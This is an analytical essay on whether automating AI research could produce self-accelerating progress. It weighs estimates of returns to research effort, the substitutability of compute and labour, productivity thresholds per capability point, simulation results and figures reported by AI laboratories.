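Eth and Davidson use the same estimates but are more optimistic about r for AI software. They start from the computer vision figure of 1.4 and mention a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI that put language models at least as high. They then make three adjustments:

| Adjustment | Reason | Effect on r |
|---|---|---|
| Other software gains | Fine-tuning, better tools around the model and faster running multiply the gains from training | Up to 2 times higher |
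| New capabilities | Efficiency at old tasks misses the value of new ones | Perhaps another 2 times higher |
| Fixed hardware | Past researchers had ever more compute for experiments | From about 1–4 down to 0.5–2 |

They conclude that self-sustaining acceleration is reasonably likely but far from certain. Their final range is 0.5 to 2, with a geometric midpoint of exactly 1, the threshold for acceleration. This result depends on the sizes of these adjustments, which are judgements rather than measurements. Without the two upward adjustments, halving the original 1.4 to account for fixed hardware would give 0.7, which is below the threshold.

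The upward adjustments are reasonable in principle. ChatGPT, for instance, was much more useful than the model it was built from, and a measure of training compute would not capture most of that improvement. But nobody has a good way to express such an improvement as a number of doublings, and an estimate that included it would also have to count the effort that went into it.

Eth and Davidson also estimate r for algorithms in general. In a survey of many families of algorithms, the median rate of improvement on large problems was 28% a year. The number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which suggests an r of 4. Eth and Davidson advise treating this estimate with great caution, since most programmers do not work on improving algorithms. The same survey found that nearly half of the families had barely improved in decades. Researchers tend to measure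 progress in fields that have made some, so the five fields above may be more successful than average.

### Counting research effort

Counting authors may overstate how fast research effort grew. The computer vision estimate implies that the number of authors rose about 1.9-fold a year. A field growing this fast has many beginners, who may contribute less than the average researcher. If effective effort rose only 1.5-fold a year, the ratio would be 2.3 instead of 1.45.

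Head counts also leave out ideas from other fields. On the NanoGPT speedrun, the largest part of the gain came from papers and libraries by other people. Bloom and colleagues gave up on studying the falling price of light because they could not count all the research that contributed, from electric generators to LEDs. Leaving out such work probably makes r look too low in a young field, because the field's own head count grows quickly from a small base while the older fields it borrows from usually grow more slowly.

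Growth in compute has the opposite effect. If researchers made faster progress because they could run more experiments each year, counting only researchers as the research input attributes gains to them that partly came from compute, and the estimate of r is too high.

The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. People may join a field because it is already improving quickly. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to correct for this in the chess data but did not find one. They say the bias could make the estimates too high or too low.

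### Gains that depend on scale

Efficiency is as hard to measure as effort. According to a widely used 2024 estimate, language model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for this gain by training small models with and without the main inventions of the period. Together, the inventions they tested made training less than 10 times more efficient. Adding published estimates for those they couldn't test brought the total to less than 100 times.

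They also found that the gains from individual changes don't simply multiply. Multiplying the gains measured one at a time gives a 21.7-fold increase in the models' efficiency, but the changes together produced a 7.9-fold increase.

Most of the missing progress seems to come from inventions that help large models much more than small ones. The main one is the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, to Transformers, the design behind most current language models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate this gap to a factor of 352 at the compute budgets of notable models in 2023. A better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more in large models, adds a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes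 make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that the researchers account for in total.

Some of this apparent progress required no new research. If a developer trained the same kind of Transformer every year with more compute, the design would seem to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM trained with the same compute, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. It wouldn't improve at all relative to an ordinary Transformer. This kind of progress would stop if compute stopped growing, so an r calculated from it would be too high for a scenario with fixed hardware.

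This does not mean that r is low at today's scale. A company that already had enormous computing power would immediately get the full benefit of a new invention as important as the Transformer. But the company might struggle to find it, because the invention could look unremarkable in small tests. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most compute to discover and test.

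Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that researchers developed algorithms for large scales because they expected compute to keep growing. With a fixed supply of compute, researchers or their AI systems might instead concentrate on getting more out of small training runs, as many university laboratories already do.

The extrapolation is uncertain. The largest Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained has 29 million parameters, and small errors in the measured slope become large errors at the scale of 2023 models. The LSTMs might also have done better with more tuning, since few researchers have studied how to scale them up.

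### Language models at the frontier

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r directly for the companies that build the leading language models. They assume that efficiency tripled each year and that research effort, including both staff and compute, did too. This gives an r of 1, which is the threshold.

The result changes a great deal with the estimate of efficiency. The next table keeps their assumption about effort and varies only the growth in efficiency:

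| Estimate of efficiency growth | Growth per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Small models, 2012–2023 | 1.3 times | 0.25 |
| Models at each year's typical compute budget, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times | 0.67 |
| Training before any fine-tuning, 2024 estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| Eth and Davidson's compromise between training and running costs | 4 times | 1.3 |
| All software improvements, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

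The first two rows come from Gundlach and colleagues' results, and the last from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, as Cunningham and colleagues report it. The estimates cover different periods and different parts of the software, which explains some of the spread. But the published growth rates vary enough to support an r well below 1 or well above it.

Even estimates that agree may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three estimates that the compute required halves every six to eight months. Two concern the compute needed to train a model, and the third concerns the compute needed to run one. The post attributes most of the third decline to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Distillation reduces the compute needed to run a model that performs well, but developers have to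 train the larger model first.

The assumption that research effort grows threefold a year is already out of date. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than assumed, efficiency would have to grow much faster too to keep r at 1. Cunningham and colleagues could not include this change because no company publishes how much it spends on running AI systems for research.

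### Experiments that could settle the question

More historical data of the same kind would probably not narrow the range much. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, then compare the teams' progress. Companies put more people on projects that already look promising, and random assignment would keep this from distorting the comparison. For example, if doubling a team's staff while holding compute fixed raised its rate of progress by 41%, λ for labour would be 0.5.

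Such a trial would be expensive, so they suggest cheaper versions. A company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. It could also ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper still. Managers' guesses would be much weaker evidence than a trial, but managers know things about their own projects that outsiders don't.

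These experiments would reveal more about λ than about β. To measure β, a company would have to give similar teams the same program at different stages of its development and see how much more slowly they improve it at the later stages. This is difficult with AI researchers. When METR started its agents from an old speedrun record, they seemed to remember later records.

In a controlled experiment from September 2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested whether gains since 2019 came from better models or better data, a related question. For models, they compared the design of GPT-2 with that of OLMo-2, a recent open model with newer optimizers and many smaller changes. For data, they compared about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had recommended with a much larger collection drawn from the whole web, which a trained classifier had filtered to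 keep the text most likely to improve a model.

Data accounted for most of the improvement, though Patel and Han warn against concluding that the work on models mattered much less. This complicates estimates of r that measure research effort by counting people who publish machine-learning papers. Much of the relevant effort may have gone into collecting and filtering text, which often produces no paper, and nobody knows how fast that effort grew.

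It is also unclear whether automated researchers could keep improving the data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of data would slow an acceleration but not prevent it. AI systems can do some of the data filtering themselves, but data about how people do their jobs may take years to collect.

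## Whether automated AI research would speed itself up

The argument that progress accelerates when r exceeds 1 assumes that thinking is the only input to research. AI researchers also need processors for their experiments, and a company can improve its software much faster than it can build a data centre. Whether automated research would speed itself up therefore depends partly on how far extra thinking can advance research with a fixed number of processors.

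### How scarce compute could limit progress

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. In a standard economic formula, which Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply to AI research, σ stays constant:

research input = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

K is experimental compute, L is research labour (human or automated), and a is the weight on compute. When σ is above 1, a laboratory can make up for scarce compute with more labour, but when σ is below 1, scarce compute limits research output no matter how much labour is added.

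Suppose the weights are equal, K and L both start at 1, and ρ = −0.2, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.83. As labour grows, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero and the research input approaches 0.5^(−5) = 32. Unlimited researchers would therefore raise output at most 32-fold. The next table shows how many times the research input grows when compute stays fixed:

| Increase in research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
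|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 10 | 32 | 266 |
| 1 million times | 2.0 | 24 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | No limit | No limit |

A 32-fold ceiling would still allow very fast progress. If the pace rose in proportion to the research input, a year's progress would take 11 days. But a laboratory would need an enormous workforce to get near the ceiling, since a thousand times as many researchers give only a tenfold increase in research input. The ceiling also changes a lot with small changes in ρ, from 1,024-fold at ρ = −0.1 to less than 6-fold at ρ = −0.4.

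Tom Davidson of Forethought replies that economists' estimates of σ may not carry over to AI research. The main estimate he discusses measures how easily manufacturing plants replace workers with machines. A factory worker without a machine can do little, but a researcher short of processors can run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early or work out more of the answer beforehand. It is unknown how much these savings would help if labour grew a thousandfold.

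### Four laboratories and two answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ for AI research itself, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how each company's research compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The companies bought so much more compute that the share of their budgets going to wages fell, which suggests that compute can replace labour. This version of the estimate gave a σ of 2.58.

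Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. In the second version, research depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and each experiment gets more expensive as the models grow. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

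A hypothetical example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth relative to wages, and a company buys 100 times as much compute per researcher. It seems to be replacing labour with compute, and σ is ln 100 / ln 10 = 2. But if its largest model now also needs 100 times as much compute, the company can run only as many large experiments per researcher as before, and each costs ten times as much relative to wages. It did not run fewer when their price rose, so it apparently has no substitute for large experiments, and σ is 0.

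The data are too weak to settle which version is right. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and some of the wages and processor types are guesses. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, and they concede that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. A later estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, is that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

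The choice between the two versions matters a great deal for automated research. If σ is above 1, growth keeps accelerating whenever r is above 1. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, r has to exceed 2. If σ is below 1, growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers could produce the same acceleration without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

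Better software might ease the limit by reducing the compute each experiment needs. If a new training method halves that compute, the same processors can run twice as many experiments, so K in effect grows along with L. This doesn't help in the second version if the laboratory uses the same method to train a more capable model, because its experiments then have to grow too.

Much therefore depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) judge the evidence to be mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and automated research might improve their methods for doing so. But the tests of new optimizers showed that an advantage in a small model can shrink in a larger one.

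### The 15% condition

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) would have to raise research productivity for AI progress to accelerate with no growth in staff or hardware. This approach does not require them to choose a value of σ.

Their feedback loop has three links. More efficient software produces a more capable model, the model makes research more productive, and the research improves the software again. In Epoch AI's data, models trained with twice as much compute score about 4.5 points higher, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect. With their central estimate of r = 1, research productivity must then double over those 4.5 points for the next doubling of efficiency to arrive as quickly as the last. In their notation, the loop accelerates if

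r × ε × 6.5 > 1.

Here ε is the proportional rise in research productivity per ECI point, and 6.5 is the number of points gained when compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). If r = 1, ε must exceed 0.154, or roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The best available estimate of the actual gain in engineers' productivity is about 9% per ECI point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the ECI than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. Studies from early 2025 had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster, while Anthropic's engineers later said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point.

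Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2% to 4% per point by the same calculation. Research also speeds up by less than the engineers do, because labour is only one of its inputs.

However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the first eight points had raised productivity by only 20% and the next eight produced the rest of the fourfold gain, the recent figure would be 15% per point, which is at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the return to each point is rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

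The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on r. The required gain rises to 23% per point if r is 0.67, one of the values in the previous section, and falls to 7% if r is 2.1, which comes from the highest estimate of efficiency growth. At 7%, the current 9% would already be enough. Even if the survey is accurate, the conclusion that AI has not yet reached self-sustaining acceleration therefore depends on which value of r is correct.

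Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second way to estimate ε that needs no survey. Suppose a model that scores one point higher is worth as much as having a fraction γ more copies of the old model. Older data on the tradeoff between training and inference compute give a γ of 0.15 to 0.3. Multiplying γ by the share of research spending that pays for running AI systems as researchers gives ε. Even with γ = 0.3, that share would have to be just over half for ε to reach 15.4%. Companies don't publish the share, but it was probably small until recently.

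### Adding better choice of experiments

More capable models may also waste less experimental compute. Jaffe and Sherburn used TasteVal, their test of how well models choose experiments, to add this effect to the calculation. Since GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled every 4.6 ECI points, compared with every 15.7 points before. At the newer rate, each point makes experimental compute about 15% more effective (ln 2 / 4.6 = 0.151).

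That is close to the 15.4% threshold, but it applies only to the share of research spending that goes on experiments directed by AI. The total gain per ECI point is

0.151 × experiments' share + γ × AI researchers' share.

The next table applies this formula to four ways of dividing a research budget. The total has to exceed 15.4%.

| Experiments | AI researchers | People | Gain if γ = 0.15 | Gain if γ = 0.2 | Gain if γ = 0.3 |
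|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 15.0% | 17.5% | 22.5% |
| 20% | 47% | 33% | 10.1% | 12.4% | 17.1% |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 10.0% | 11.7% | 15.0% |
| 60% | 7% | 33% | 10.1% | 10.4% | 11.1% |

Jaffe and Sherburn find that a fully automated laboratory would pass the threshold under almost any split of its budget if γ is above about 0.21, as it is in most of the estimated range. If a third of spending still goes to people, the laboratory passes only if γ is in the upper half of that range, and it never passes if experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. In this calculation, a better model does not make the human researchers more productive, so spending on them weakens the feedback loop.

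The last row is probably the closest to a laboratory of the recent past. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, and most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments. A laboratory can move towards the first row only if AI takes over tasks that people still do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways in which AI progress feeds back into research. Greater efficiency provides more AI labour for tasks that AI can already do. Greater capability lets AI do new tasks, so only this second kind of progress would move a laboratory towards full automation.

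The 4.6-point figure has a 95% interval of 3.1 to 8.8 points. At 8.8 points, the fully automated laboratory with an even split and γ = 0.2 would gain 13.9% per point and miss the threshold. Jaffe and Sherburn also assume that models improve as quickly at choosing experiments in frontier research as they do in small tests on one processor, and that the estimates of γ don't already include this skill. Part of the recent rise in the multiplier may also come from experts' progress slowing during a run.

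### The AI Futures Model

Jaffe and Sherburn also put their result into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The model allows for a "taste-only singularity", in which better research judgement alone makes each doubling of AI's contribution to research come sooner than the last. With the settings that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, used in August 2026, this happened in 51% of 10,000 simulations. His settings imply that research taste doubles about every 8 ECI points. Replacing that figure with 4.6 raised the share to 88%.

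The median arrival date of superintelligence also moved earlier, from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the share of simulations in which it arrives before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%.

Jaffe and Sherburn describe these results as naive extrapolations, not forecasts. The results hold only if the recent trend continues for years and the parts of research taste that TasteVal doesn't measure, such as deciding which problems are worth solving, improve just as fast. The second condition looks doubtful, because AI models did much worse on work that needed judgement in METR's and Epoch AI's tests. The substitution mainly shows how sensitive the model is to the speed at which research taste improves, which forecasters had previously set by judgement.

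### Linked feedback loops

The calculations so far follow a single feedback loop through software research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors, such as software and hardware, in which advances in one make the others more productive. In the model, higher economic output also funds more research, and growth becomes explosive if these loops together overcome diminishing returns.

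Feedback loops in software and hardware can sustain growth together even if each would fade out alone. Suppose an improvement in software leads to a further software improvement 0.7 times as large and a hardware improvement 0.4 times as large. Suppose also that a hardware improvement leads to a further hardware improvement 0.7 times as large and a software improvement 0.4 times as large. On its own, each sector's gains would shrink by 30% in every round. Together, an initial gain of 1 in either sector leads to gains of 0.7 and 0.4, or 1.1 in total, and the next round brings 1.21.

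In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity, meaning infinite growth, within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate don't change this result if automation advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues point out that there are no good data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they would slow research.

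Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows that a group of laboratories that learn from one another can pass the threshold for self-amplifying progress even if none would pass it alone. A measurement inside one company could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry.

Burtsev also shows that the time needed to develop each new model limits how fast progress can accelerate. If each improvement leads to further improvements twice as large, but only after a six-month development cycle, the extra gains can at most double every six months, however much research the laboratory does in the meantime. Feedback loops that depend on new hardware are slower still, because factories have to make each new chip.

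Self-amplification would be hard to recognize near the threshold. In Burtsev's model, progress can be fast without it, for example when a company buys more processors, and self-amplification can begin before anyone can see progress speeding up. A steep rise in benchmark scores is therefore weak evidence either way.

### What the laboratories report

The companies that could measure these loops directly have published several figures about their own research, but most of these figures measure how much work AI does rather than how fast the research advances.

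At Anthropic, the reported gain from AI is smaller when the measure is closer to research progress. Cunningham and colleagues report that the company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Its staff put their own productivity gain at about four times. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, though probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

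Forecasters disagree about how much staff productivity must rise to double the overall pace of AI progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling its own pace would take an uplift of about 40-fold, roughly ten times what its staff reported. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that about fivefold would be enough. By its interpretation, the AI Futures Model implies about eightfold. If σ is 1, these figures imply labour weights of 0.19, 0.43 and 0.33 respectively in the formula for research input. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much research depends on compute.

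AI systems are also taking over larger pieces of work. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures from September 2026, according to which AI did 26% of the company's research and development work in August with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. If that share keeps rising, Anthropic will move closer to the full automation that Jaffe and Sherburn's result requires. But the share doesn't measure how important the tasks were or how long they would have taken people.

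OpenAI published figures on its own research operation in September. Its coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, according to Mink in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*. Fortune (2026) reports that experiments per researcher in mid-August were at their highest level since OpenAI began tracking them in January 2025. More experiments probably mean faster research, but the experiments could also be smaller or less useful than before.

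People still do much of the directing. More than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and researchers handed the agents very little high-level planning. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, says that AI is speeding up the company's work but can't yet design and develop its own successor without help.

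### The strongest arguments on each side

The best argument for a large acceleration is that it doesn't require σ to be above 1. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one company's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of researchers. With a σ of 0.83, a thousandfold increase in labour would raise the research input tenfold, even with experimental compute fixed. At ten times the current pace, a year's progress would take about five weeks.

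Running millions of AI researchers would use processors that their experiments also need. If the company split its compute evenly between the researchers and their experiments, the increase would be about fivefold. That is still large, but the extra researchers would achieve almost nothing if σ is close to zero, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version.

If r is also high and nothing else gets in the way, progress would keep speeding up. Chan and colleagues use estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, and calculate that the pace would rise tenfold within about 18 months of full automation. These estimates have the same weaknesses as those in the previous section, but the argument works even if today's AI is below the threshold, as long as the gains per ECI point keep rising. There is some evidence that AI's research judgement is improving. When Anthropic compared AI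 and human decisions about research, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

The strongest argument on the other side is that AI may speed up only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which total compute use is the sum of what two processes use. If each uses half of the total and AI cuts one to almost nothing, overall efficiency doubles and then stops improving until AI can improve the other process too. This would look like an acceleration while it lasted. AI may well be better at improving code that can be scored quickly and reliably than at inventing new architectures, and getting better at such optimization would not necessarily make a model better at other kinds of work.

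In METR's speedrun study, the agents' gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, which supports this argument. Cunningham and colleagues take this as evidence that the feedback from running more AI researchers is currently weak. However, the newer models in Prime Intellect's tests kept making gains for longer, though they started from an easier point.

Some research also has to happen in sequence. Chan and colleagues note that training a frontier model can take three months or more, and Epoch AI argues that limits on parallel research could delay a singularity. A laboratory can avoid some of the wait by improving an existing model after its main training run, but it is unclear how far this can go.

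Published forecasts differ partly because they concern different events. In a METR study from August 2025, experts and superforecasters (forecasters with exceptional records) estimated the chance that growth in effective compute, which combines hardware and software progress, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave 20% and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without human help would exist by the end of 2028. Such a system could exist without progress speeding up, if building each successor took as long as it does now.
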